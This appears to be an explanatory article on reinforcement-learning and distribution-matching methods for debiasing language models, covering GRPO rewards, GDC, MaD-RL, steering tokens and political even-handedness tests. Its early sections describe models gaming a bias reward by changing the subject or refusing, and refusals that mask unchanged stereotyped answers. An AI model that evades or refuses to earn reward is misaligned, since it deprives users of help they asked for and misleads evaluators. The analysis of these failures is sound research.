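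The argument is reasonable for the activist, since nothing in the sentence reveals the person's gender and the completed sentence makes sense. It is weaker for the other two examples. A reader learns nothing about the jihadist claim from a remark about a friend in the army, but a direct reply could have said the claim is false. TruthfulQA cannot resolve the question either, because it contains no writing instructions. A better test would include harmless instructions, such as filling a blank with "is" or "are", to see whether the model ignores those too.

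### Why evasive answers earn a high reward

The reward model learned from single sentences without prompts, so its score contains no measure of relevance. A sentence about a friend in the army has nothing biased in it and should score well after any prompt. A rebuttal has to mention the stereotype it rejects, and may score lower because it resembles the biased sentences in the training data. Suppose GRPO samples these four responses to a prejudiced comment:

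| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the stereotype | 0.2 | −1.66 |
| Explains why the stereotype is wrong | 0.7 | +0.09 |
| Talks about the weather | 0.9 | +0.79 |
| Talks about a friend | 0.9 | +0.79 |

The update discourages the stereotype, as intended, but encourages each change of subject about nine times as strongly as the rebuttal. The changes of subject gain here because they receive a higher reward than the rebuttal, whereas bland text gained in the earlier example with three responses because the model already produced it often.

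The DPO data for BiasGRPO also contain evasive answers. The instructions for writing the favourable responses called for polite refusals of hateful or baiting prompts, and one favourable response is "I am not equipped to answer that question." But GRPO used none of these responses, and the DPO model, which was trained on them, filled in the blank as asked. The evasions in the printed examples therefore probably come from the reward rather than from imitating these responses.

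The BBQ test could not detect this problem, because a model that always answered "can't be determined" would score 100 percent. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) instructed models to avoid bias and tested them on BBQ's clear questions too. The models often chose "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. That experiment used prompts instead of reinforcement learning, but rewarding a model only on ambiguous questions could have the same effect.

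Refusals can also make a model look less biased without changing the answers it gives. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety products, tested seven recent models. When asked to choose between people from different groups for a position or resource, the models refused 16.1 percent of the time on average, and 98 percent of their remaining answers followed the stereotype. In a fill-in test on caste, they refused 8.7 percent of prompts with negative descriptions and 1.0 percent of those with positive ones. They sometimes declined to call a low-caste person polluted but almost always agreed to call a Brahmin pure. The researchers did not compare models before and after training, so they cannot show that training caused the refusals.

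### Adding rewards for relevance and fluency

A developer can make evasion less profitable by rewarding quality explicitly. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, did this for kinds of discrimination found in China, such as prejudice against people from certain regions, ethnic groups or occupations. They trained Llama 3.1 on English prompts that language models had written, with four responses per prompt. The reward has six parts, each between 0 and 1:

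- Fairness is the probability that a classifier assigns to the response being neutral.
- Relevance is the similarity between the prompt and the response, each represented as a list of numbers: (cosine similarity + 1)/2.
- Originality is 1 − ρ², where ρ measures how many words the response shares with the prompt. It discourages copying the question.
- Length falls as the response departs from a target length. It is also lower if the text seems to stop too early.
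- Fluency is higher when a small language model finds the text predictable.
- Non-repetition is the share of three-word sequences that do not repeat earlier ones.

The five parts of the quality score have fixed weights: 0.30 for relevance, 0.25 for length, 0.20 for originality, 0.15 for fluency and 0.10 for non-repetition. The weight of fairness relative to quality rises during training. In the first 30 percent of steps, fairness has a weight of 0.6 and quality has 1.2. The two weights are equal in the middle of training, and in the last 30 percent of steps fairness has 1.4 and quality has 0.8. The total reward is the weighted average, so each part has the following share.

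| Part | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 33.3% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Relevance | 20.0% | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Length | 16.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| Originality | 13.3% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Fluency | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Non-repetition | 6.7% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

By the end of training, the relevance score does little to discourage evasion. If a response changes the subject and its cosine similarity to the prompt drops from 0.8 to 0.2, its relevance score falls by 0.3 and its total reward by 0.033. A rise of only 0.05 in the probability of being neutral would offset that loss. Early in training, it would take a rise of 0.18.

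Deng and Ji report that fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93, fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87, and relevance rose from 0.81 to 0.84. They conclude that training made the model fairer without making it less fluent or informative. However, none of these scores measures informativeness, and all three measures appear to be the same as parts of the reward, so they are weak evidence for this conclusion. Deng and Ji also did not train a model on the fairness reward alone, so we can't tell how much the other five parts of the reward helped preserve quality.

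The fairness classifier was 99.7 percent accurate on its validation data, possibly only because the examples were easy. Language models had written most of them, and the biased ones may have been obvious. The classifier could miss subtler prejudice in the trained model's responses. The description of the training also gives the learning rate as 0.00002 in one place and 0.00005 in another.

### Bias that a response does not reveal

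Some bias shows only when responses are compared. Linguists have long studied it by playing listeners the same message in two dialects and asking what they think of each speaker. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this test to see whether preference training reduces language models' hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English.

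They gave Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, prompts such as "A person who says … is", and inserted a tweet in either African American or standard English. For a trait such as "lazy" or "brilliant", the association score is the average of

log( P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | standard English) )

over many pairs of tweets. A positive score means that the model links the trait more closely with African American English. In a second version, where the tweets differed in meaning, they averaged the probabilities for each dialect before taking the logarithm.

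They trained the model on a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, separately with DPO, ORPO (a related method), and RLOO (a form of REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline). They also tested Meta's own chat version, Llama 3 Instruct. The last two columns below are differences calculated from their averages. A positive difference means the model links African American English more with bad traits than with good ones, or more with low-prestige jobs than with high-prestige ones.

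| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference, traits | Difference, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| With DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| With ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.118 |
| With RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.159 |

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that training barely changed the covert bias, because the overall relation between a trait's favourability and its score kept the same shape. But the differences in the table were larger after every kind of training, and DPO roughly quadrupled the difference for jobs. The smaller changes may be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error for these averages.

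The experiment is only indirect evidence about classifier rewards, because the training data concerned helpfulness and harmlessness in general and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. The RLOO run may not have worked at all. The researchers name one reward model for it in the main text and another in the appendix. The trained model's average score rose only from 0.062 to 0.064 under one and fell from −6.84 to −7.10 under the other.

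There is still good reason to doubt that a bias classifier would do better. A model might call the writer of one tweet lazy and the writer of another clever without mentioning a social group in either answer. The prejudice lies in how the answers vary with dialect, which a classifier that reads one response at a time cannot detect. A reward based on matched pairs could detect it if the pairs differed in dialect.

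Covert bias remains common in newer models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten language models on judgments related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall.

Rewarding a model for avoiding any mention of race could even be counterproductive, because in one test, making a model more aware of race reduced its bias. *Aligned but Blind* altered the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model so that it represented "black" and "white" as races instead of colours. The share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

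## Setting the share of women in generated biographies

Only 7.4 percent of the biographies generated by a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies were about women. No single biography is unfair, so a classifier that scores one text at a time has nothing to penalise. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) instead sets a target for the output as a whole, which is that half of all biographies should be about women. Its method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), raised the share to 36.7 percent.

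### Why a fixed reward overshoots

Suppose a developer gives every biography of a woman a reward of 1 and every biography of a man a reward of 0. If the share of women is s, the average reward is

J = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

The average reward is highest at s = 1, so training pushes the model to write only about women. Swapping the rewards would push it to write only about men, and equal rewards would favour no share over any other. No pair of fixed rewards can make one half the single best share, because the average reward changes linearly with s.

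### The closest distribution with the right share

GDC starts from a target distribution instead of a reward. Let φ(x) be 1 if text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions that give women a share of one half, GDC looks for the distribution p with the smallest divergence KL(p ‖ π₀) from the original model π₀. A known result in information theory gives its form:

p(x) = π₀(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

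λ works like a fairness weight, but the method calculates it from the target share. The method raises the probability of every biography of a woman by one factor and lowers that of every biography of a man by another. Any two biographies of women keep their relative probabilities, so p is as varied and fluent as the original model.

Suppose the original share of women is 10 percent. Their odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so exp(λ) is 9 and λ is 2.20. Z is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Each biography of a woman becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely, and each biography of a man 1/1.8 = 0.56 times as likely. The divergence is

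KL(p ‖ π₀) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Writing only about women would take ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Over a text of 40 tokens, 0.51 nats is about 0.013 per token, so balancing the genders requires very little change to the language itself.

For a real model, GDC samples 20,000 texts, weights each by exp(λφ), and adjusts λ until the weighted share of women is close enough to the target. A developer can add further requirements, such as that 40 percent of the biographies be about scientists, each with its own φ and λ.

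Changing the model as little as possible also preserves stereotypes about professions, because λ multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by the same factor in every profession. If women were 20 percent of actors and 2 percent of footballers, a factor of 9 would make them 69 percent of actors and 16 percent of footballers.

### Training towards the target

The formula gives the relative probability of any text but no practical way to generate texts. GDC therefore trains a policy π to imitate p by reducing KL(p ‖ π). It samples texts from a model q, which at first is the original model, and for each text moves the policy's parameters along

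( π₀(x) exp(λφ(x)) / q(x) ) ∇log π(x)

This update resembles a policy gradient with the bracketed term in place of the reward. At the start, the term is 9 for a text about a woman and 1 for a text about a man. Among 100 texts, the 10 about women have a total weight of 90, the same as the 90 about men, so the policy learns as if from balanced data. GDC replaces q with the current policy whenever it estimates that the policy is closer to p than q is.

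In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) improve GDC by subtracting a baseline to reduce noise. They call this version GDC++ and show that the average of the bracket is exactly Z. The next table gives the resulting advantages in the example when the policy generates its own samples and differs from the original model only in its share of women.

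| Current share of women | Advantage, biography of a woman | Advantage, biography of a man |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.20 | −0.80 |
| 30% | +1.20 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.51 | +1.20 |

A fixed reward would still favour women at 70 percent, but here the advantage changes sign as soon as the share passes one half.

### Results for biographies

Khalifa and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. According to a count they cite, 18.6 percent of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, so the model seems to have exaggerated an existing imbalance. They set only the share of women in one experiment and the shares of four professions at once in another.

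| Subject | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Four more experiments required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women.

| Required profession | Share in that profession, before | After | Share of women, after |
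|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

All the shares moved towards their targets, but the share of women never passed 38 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that a network cannot fully meet some requirements without memorising its training texts. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts it had generated that contained the word "amazing". The model predicted unseen texts of this kind best when only 56 percent of its output contained the word.

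The share of women may have a simpler explanation, because the policy was probably trained toward about 40 percent rather than 50, and it came close to that. The search for λ stops when the squared error falls below 0.01, so the share can be about 10 points off the target. A search that began at the original 7.4 percent would stop just above 40 percent. Korbak and colleagues used the same tolerance and estimated that the target distribution was 0.39 nats from the original model. Moving from 7.4 to 40 percent takes 0.41 nats, while moving to 50 percent takes 0.65. This doesn't explain the result for scientists, because the same tolerance would have put the target for them at 30 percent or more.

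The measure of gender is also crude. It counts a biography as about a woman based on the share of its pronouns that are female. Some of the printed texts break off before any pronoun appears, and the measure presumably doesn't count these as about women. The 63.3 percent of biographies not counted as about women may therefore include many that are not clearly about men.

There is little evidence on quality. On the same task, Korbak and colleagues found that models trained with GDC and GDC++ were 0.71 and 0.66 nats from the original model, when the target required only an estimated 0.39. Training therefore changed more than the share of women. Variety hardly changed, within or between texts. Neither team had people rate the biographies or checked how they describe women. In the samples that Khalifa and colleagues print, one woman is "a female volleyball player" and another "a female badminton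 player", while the men are described as footballers or swimmers with no mention of their sex.

### How reward maximisation leads to repetition

Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with reinforcement learning, but only on 17 requirements that every text should meet, such as containing a certain word or having a positive tone. The reinforcement learning methods included REINFORCE, with a reward for meeting the requirement, and PPO with a KL penalty, following a 2019 method by Ziegler and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six such requirements. Neither study used these methods to set a share, so there is no direct evidence that GDC balances gender better than they do.

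The next table gives Korbak and colleagues' results for positive sentiment. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap with one another, so lower is better.

| Model | Positive texts | Divergence from original (nats) | Distinct words within a text | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 17% | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 80.07 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 98% | 5.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
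| GDC | 59% | 1.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GDC++ | 60% | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

REINFORCE met the requirement every time but produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". With the KL penalty, individual texts stayed fluent, but the model sometimes repeated whole sentences across samples. In Khalifa and colleagues' test of very positive texts, two sentences made up 7,978 of 10,000 samples, and one of them thanked readers for supporting journalism. Counting distinct words within each text cannot detect repetition across texts. GDC's texts were more varied, but about 40 percent of those in the table were not positive.

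The comparison puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage. The PPO runs adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near 6 nats, more than three times the ln(1/0.17) = 1.8 nats needed to make every text positive while preserving the original variety. A stricter limit might have prevented some of the repetition. GDC was also inefficient, since it diverged by 1.9 nats but made only 59 percent of its texts positive.

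Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC's fluency only with that of two methods that do not use reinforcement learning. GDC's positive texts had a perplexity of 13.5, compared with 29.3 for PPLM and 76.5 for CTRL, a larger model that users steer with control codes. The scoring model was also a GPT-2, which assigns lower perplexity to text that resembles GPT-2's own.

### The target behind a KL penalty

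Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum under a KL penalty is a distribution of the same form as GDC's target. The two are identical if the reward is φ and β equals 1/λ.

A fixed reward can therefore produce a chosen share if the KL penalty has exactly the right strength. In the two-outcome example, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman gives an optimum of 50 percent women at β = 0.455, 23 percent at β = 1, and 94 percent at β = 0.2. Korbak and colleagues left the penalised method out of their tests on shares because they considered it unsuitable. But a developer could calculate λ as GDC does, set β to 1/λ, and train with PPO, as long as β stays fixed during training.

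The penalty also affects repetition. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with a fixed set of options, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty end up always choosing the same option, even if several are equally good. With a penalty, the target keeps the original variety among biographies of women and among biographies of men.

Training can still miss this target, because the penalised objective minimises KL(π ‖ p), whereas GDC minimises KL(p ‖ π). Suppose half the biographies in p are of women and half are of men, and a policy matches p among biographies of women but writes none of men. KL(π ‖ p) is then only ln 2 = 0.69, but KL(p ‖ π) is infinite, because the policy never writes the biographies of men that make up half of p. The penalised objective therefore gives omissions a much smaller penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026)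 finds the same weakness in methods for training reasoning models, and approximates the divergence in the direction GDC uses within groups of responses.

### Matching proportions with GRPO

GDC was built for a model that writes without a prompt. MaD-RL, by Kulkarni and colleagues, applies the idea to GRPO and to models that follow instructions. It sorts the responses to each prompt into categories and rewards those in categories that occur too rarely.

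Suppose 2 of 10 biographies are about women and the target is half. The simplest reward is the target share minus the observed share, which is +0.3 for women and −0.3 for men. Another reward, derived from KL(p ‖ π), is the target share divided by the observed share, minus 1, which is +1.5 for women and −0.375 for men. This second reward is the GDC++ advantage divided by Z, with categories in place of single texts.

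The choice between these rewards may not matter for gender. With only two categories, GRPO's standardisation turns both pairs of rewards into the same advantages, +2 for women and −0.5 for men. Targets of 30 or 90 percent would also give these advantages, because standardisation can cancel the distance to the target as it can cancel λ. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which uses GRPO to train models to draw outcomes with probabilities described in the prompt, omits the division by the standard deviation.

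Kulkarni and colleagues tested language rather than gender, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to spread its maths solutions over five human languages and its programs over five programming languages. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted towards Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on another, and Python for programs. MaD-RL brought the shares close to equal in all three cases, but its typical accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone. In programming, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to between 31.7 and 35.2 percent.

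Part of this loss may come from the targets, which moved programs away from the languages the model was best at. Balancing biographies would cause a similar loss if the model were less accurate about women than about men. The GDC experiments couldn't have detected this because they didn't measure accuracy.

Training with MaD-RL can also eliminate a category. If all the responses to a prompt belong to one category, they get the same reward for proportions, which GRPO cancels. In some runs, a required category fell below 2 percent of responses. If 7.4 percent of biographies were about women, as with the original GPT-2, about 29 percent of groups of 16 biographies would include no women. Kulkarni and colleagues reduced this risk by first training the model on examples from every category. They also describe a version that counts categories across several prompts, which would suit a collection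 where each prompt names a particular person.

### Balanced examples, preference pairs and steering tokens

Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for a simple target such as equal numbers of women and men. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. They generated 100 responses per occupation and measured how far each gender's share was from one half. The table averages their results over the four models and two countries.

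| Method | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| No training | 31 points |
| Target stated in the prompt | 30 points |
| Supervised training on balanced examples | 7 points |
| DPO | 50 points |
| Steering tokens | 7 points |

A perfectly balanced model would score about 4 points by chance, so supervised training and steering tokens both did well. For steering tokens, their own method, the researchers add a special token for each gender, train the model to produce each token with the target probability, and then train it to write text that matches the token. This turns a proportion across many texts into the probability of a single token, which ordinary training can adjust directly.

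DPO made the models choose the same gender every time for a given occupation, although half of its training pairs favoured women and half favoured men. The DPO loss may explain this. If a share t of the pairs favours women, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of a woman by (t/(1 − t))^(1/β). When t is exactly one half, the odds do not change. But with β = 0.1, a common setting, 55 percent of pairs favouring women would turn an even split into 88 percent women. Small accidental imbalances in the data could therefore push an occupation to one extreme.

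Steering tokens had a clearer advantage when the target was each occupation's share of women and men in official statistics. Their average error was 10 points, compared with 16 for supervised training.

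## Treating opposing political requests alike

If a chatbot writes three careful paragraphs for a user who wants an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, but gives a few bullet points and a warning to a user who wants an essay against them, it has treated the two users unequally. A tester cannot swap a word in the request and expect the same answer, because the two essays have to make different arguments. Researchers have therefore defined political fairness in several ways, and each leads to a different reward.

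### An early experiment with GPT-2

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, tried to make the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 politically neutral. The model continued prompts such as "I am from Texas. I think". Each prompt contained a man's or woman's name, a US state, or a political topic. A classifier trained on about 120,000 news articles, each labelled by its outlet's political leaning, then scored the text from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

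Indirect bias measures how much the politics of the text depend on the keyword. For an option o, such as male names, it is

B(o) = W( S_o, S_all )

where S_o is the distribution of scores for texts with that option and S_all is the distribution for all options of the attribute. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

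Direct bias uses prompts that also state an allegiance, such as "I am a democrat" or "I am a republican". It compares the indirect bias under liberal prompts, B_L, with that under conservative prompts, B_C:

B_direct(o) = | B_L(o) − B_C(o) |

Neither measure can detect an overall political lean. If GPT-2 wrote equally liberal text after every prompt, including those from Republicans, all the distributions would match and both measures would be zero. The scale is also unclear. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, yet the study reports an indirect bias of 4.27 for immigration, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

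### Two rewards for neutral words

The first reward uses lists of 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words. Let a be a token's total distance from the liberal words in the model's vector representation, and b its total distance from the conservative ones. The reward is based on

a² + b² − | a − b |

Liu and colleagues intended the squared distances to favour tokens far from both lists, and the last term to favour tokens equally far from each. But squaring also favours unequal distances. A token with distances of 5 and 5 scores 50, while one with distances of 8 and 2 scores 68 − 6 = 62. For a fixed total distance, unequal distances score higher than equal ones whenever they differ by more than 2. A difference that large seems likely with 250 words on each list.

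The second reward gives each token −log p, where p is the higher of the probabilities that another classifier assigns to the two political sides. This is 0.69 when both sides are equally likely and 0.01 when one side has a probability of 99 percent. The method averages over the last few tokens and gives recent ones more weight. The classifier can also assign similar probabilities to both sides because a text has no political content, so a change of subject could get as high a reward as a balanced argument, as with the bias classifiers discussed earlier.

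The method also penalises KL divergence from the original model by maximising λR − KL, where R is the reward. It halves λ when the divergence reaches twice a target value and doubles λ when the divergence falls to half the target. Liu and colleagues apply these updates to the model's internal activations during text generation, so the method is closer to steering with PPLM than to ordinary training.

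| Measure | Original GPT-2 | Word-list reward | Classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect bias | 1.313 | 0.631 | 0.339 |
| Direct bias | 1.074 | 0.590 | 0.289 |
| Perplexity | 28.72 | 63.67 | 62.45 |
| Bias, human rating (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Readability, human rating (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.93 |
| Coherence with prompt, human rating (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 4.46 | 4.55 |

The classifier reward cut indirect bias by 74 percent, but the 170 crowdworkers rated its output only about half a point less biased on a seven-point scale. They also rated the word-list version as slightly less biased than the classifier version, the reverse of the automatic ranking. The classifiers used to supply the reward and to measure bias were trained on the same news dataset, so some of the automatic gain may come from shared errors. The direct bias figures also contain a mistake. The original model's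 results for the seven topics average 1.39, but the study reports 1.95 and uses it in the overall figure of 1.074.

Perplexity more than doubled, yet raters found the classifier version's text significantly more readable. This is probably because Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with a model they had trained on GPT-2's unadjusted output, so any departure from GPT-2's usual phrasing raised perplexity, whether or not it made the text worse.

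The same problem affects their test of different starting values for λ with the classifier reward.

| Attribute | Perplexity, λ = 0 | Perplexity, λ = 0.1 | Perplexity, λ = 0.9 | Fall in indirect bias, λ = 0.1 | Fall in indirect bias, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 27.88 | 53.40 | 56.70 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Location | 23.86 | 46.87 | 53.09 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Topic | 31.44 | 74.49 | 83.65 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

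The weakest setting accounts for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the rise in perplexity but less than a quarter of the reduction in bias. Much of that initial rise may not be a real loss of quality, because the scoring model was trained on text written at λ = 0. If the loss is real, a developer who uses the method at all should use it at full strength.

### Rewarding written traits in Claude

Anthropic uses a different kind of reward for its chatbot, Claude. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward responses that are closer to written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others include explaining several perspectives, respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones, and not volunteering opinions on subjects such as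 abortion.

A trait reward compares one response with one description, unlike a gap penalty such as COFFEE's. The developer therefore doesn't need to sample answers to the opposing request, and making one side's answers worse doesn't in itself raise the reward.

Such a reward does not measure whether both sides get equally good help. A detailed essay for one side and a thin one for the other could both be calm, fair in tone and close to the traits. If the scoring model treats one side's vocabulary as neutral, the trained model may learn to do the same. Anthropic does not explain how it scores closeness to a trait or how much weight the traits get relative to other rewards.

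Some traits may also conflict with helpfulness. One rules out "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", but Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A persuasive essay is meant to change people's views, so a strict reading of the trait would favour refusals or heavy caveats.

### The Paired Prompts test

To measure the result, Anthropic asks a model for help with the same political topic from two opposing perspectives. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, and analyses of evidence. A language model grades the responses on three measures:

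- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both requests get helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals is the share of responses in which the model declines to help.

A model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike but be useless, so the refusal rate is needed to detect this. A model could also help both sides equally while presenting each case as the whole truth. The measure of opposing perspectives distinguishes such a model from one that mentions objections.

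The last two measures can show whether a model treats both sides alike only when combined with the first, which compares responses within each pair. A model that added caveats to every conservative essay and no liberal essay would score 50 percent for opposing perspectives, the same as a model that added caveats to half of each.

Anthropic counts a pair of answers as even-handed if the grader's probability for that verdict is above one half, so a narrow pass counts as much as a clear one. An even-handedness score of 94 percent therefore means that 94 percent of pairs passed. It does not measure how equal the answers in each pair were.

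| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of responses, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5 percent, Sonnet 4.5 at 3 percent and Grok 4 at almost zero.

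The models were tested under unequal conditions. Anthropic ran its own models with the Claude.ai system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes one to be even-handed. Grok and Llama also had their makers' system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Later Claude models have scored about the same or slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The newest published scores, in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), are for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1 percent to 2.1 percent. The improvement was in handling humorous stories that argue a position and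 requests to persuade the user.

### A Claude model as the grader

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 test, including its own answers. A grader that shares training with the model under test may also share its standard for a balanced answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that the model's system card is mostly Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

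Anthropic checked the grades by having GPT-5 judge answers to 250 of the prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85 percent of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The six scores in the table average about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them. Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

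The graders differed most on Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments or better evidence. Claude failed these pairs, so Llama's 66 percent depends partly on Claude's stricter grading.

Claude showed no obvious sign of favouring itself, since it ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. But scores seem to vary with test conditions. When researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran Anthropic's test with GPT-5.5 as the grader, Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent instead of 95. Grok 4.3 scored only 53 percent, although Grok 4 had scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test. Differences in the grader, system prompts and model versions could all have contributed.

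### The comparison Anthropic has not published

To show what effect the trait rewards have, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without them and test both. Its 2025 account, its April update and the political results in the September system card contain no such comparison. The system card compares Claude with and without the system prompt, but both versions had the same training.

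Claude's scores therefore cannot be credited to the trait rewards. They might come from general training in helpfulness, greater ability or, in some tests, the system prompt. Gemini and Grok reached similar scores in 2025, presumably without Anthropic's traits. The rise from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 doesn't isolate the effect of the trait rewards either, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

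It is also unknown whether trait rewards made Claude's political writing worse, for example by making it vaguer or less persuasive. The Paired Prompts test could not answer this question even with the missing comparison, because two equally mediocre essays can pass as even-handed.

### A before-and-after test on a smaller model

The researchers at the Center for AI Safety did publish a before-and-after comparison, using their own rewards. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts trained helpfulness, and a judge model scored each response from refusal to full engagement. The other half trained balance, with the reward

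r = r_balance × r_help

For the balance term, the judge places each response on a scale between two prepared examples, one slanted left and one slanted right. A response in the middle scores highest. As with Anthropic's traits, the judge scores each response separately, but here the two examples provide a fixed reference point for each topic.

Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores prevents the model from earning a reward by evasion. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. An empty "both sides have a point" answer might score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness. Adding the scores would give it a reward of 1, the same as a somewhat slanted, somewhat helpful answer that scores 0.5 on each. Multiplying them gives the empty answer 0 and the other answer 0.25. Phan and colleagues argue that rewarding balance alone leads to hedging and refusals, and that rewarding helpfulness alone leads to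 answers that adopt whatever slant the prompt invites.

They tested the model on 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with requests to praise or criticise each one. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the judge in training. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers are framed symmetrically. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of all answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as one that partly helped both. The last column gives the results on Anthropic's test.

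| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Training raised all three scores and cut refusals on Anthropic's test from 4 percent to zero. The gain here can be credited to the training as a whole because the starting model is the same.

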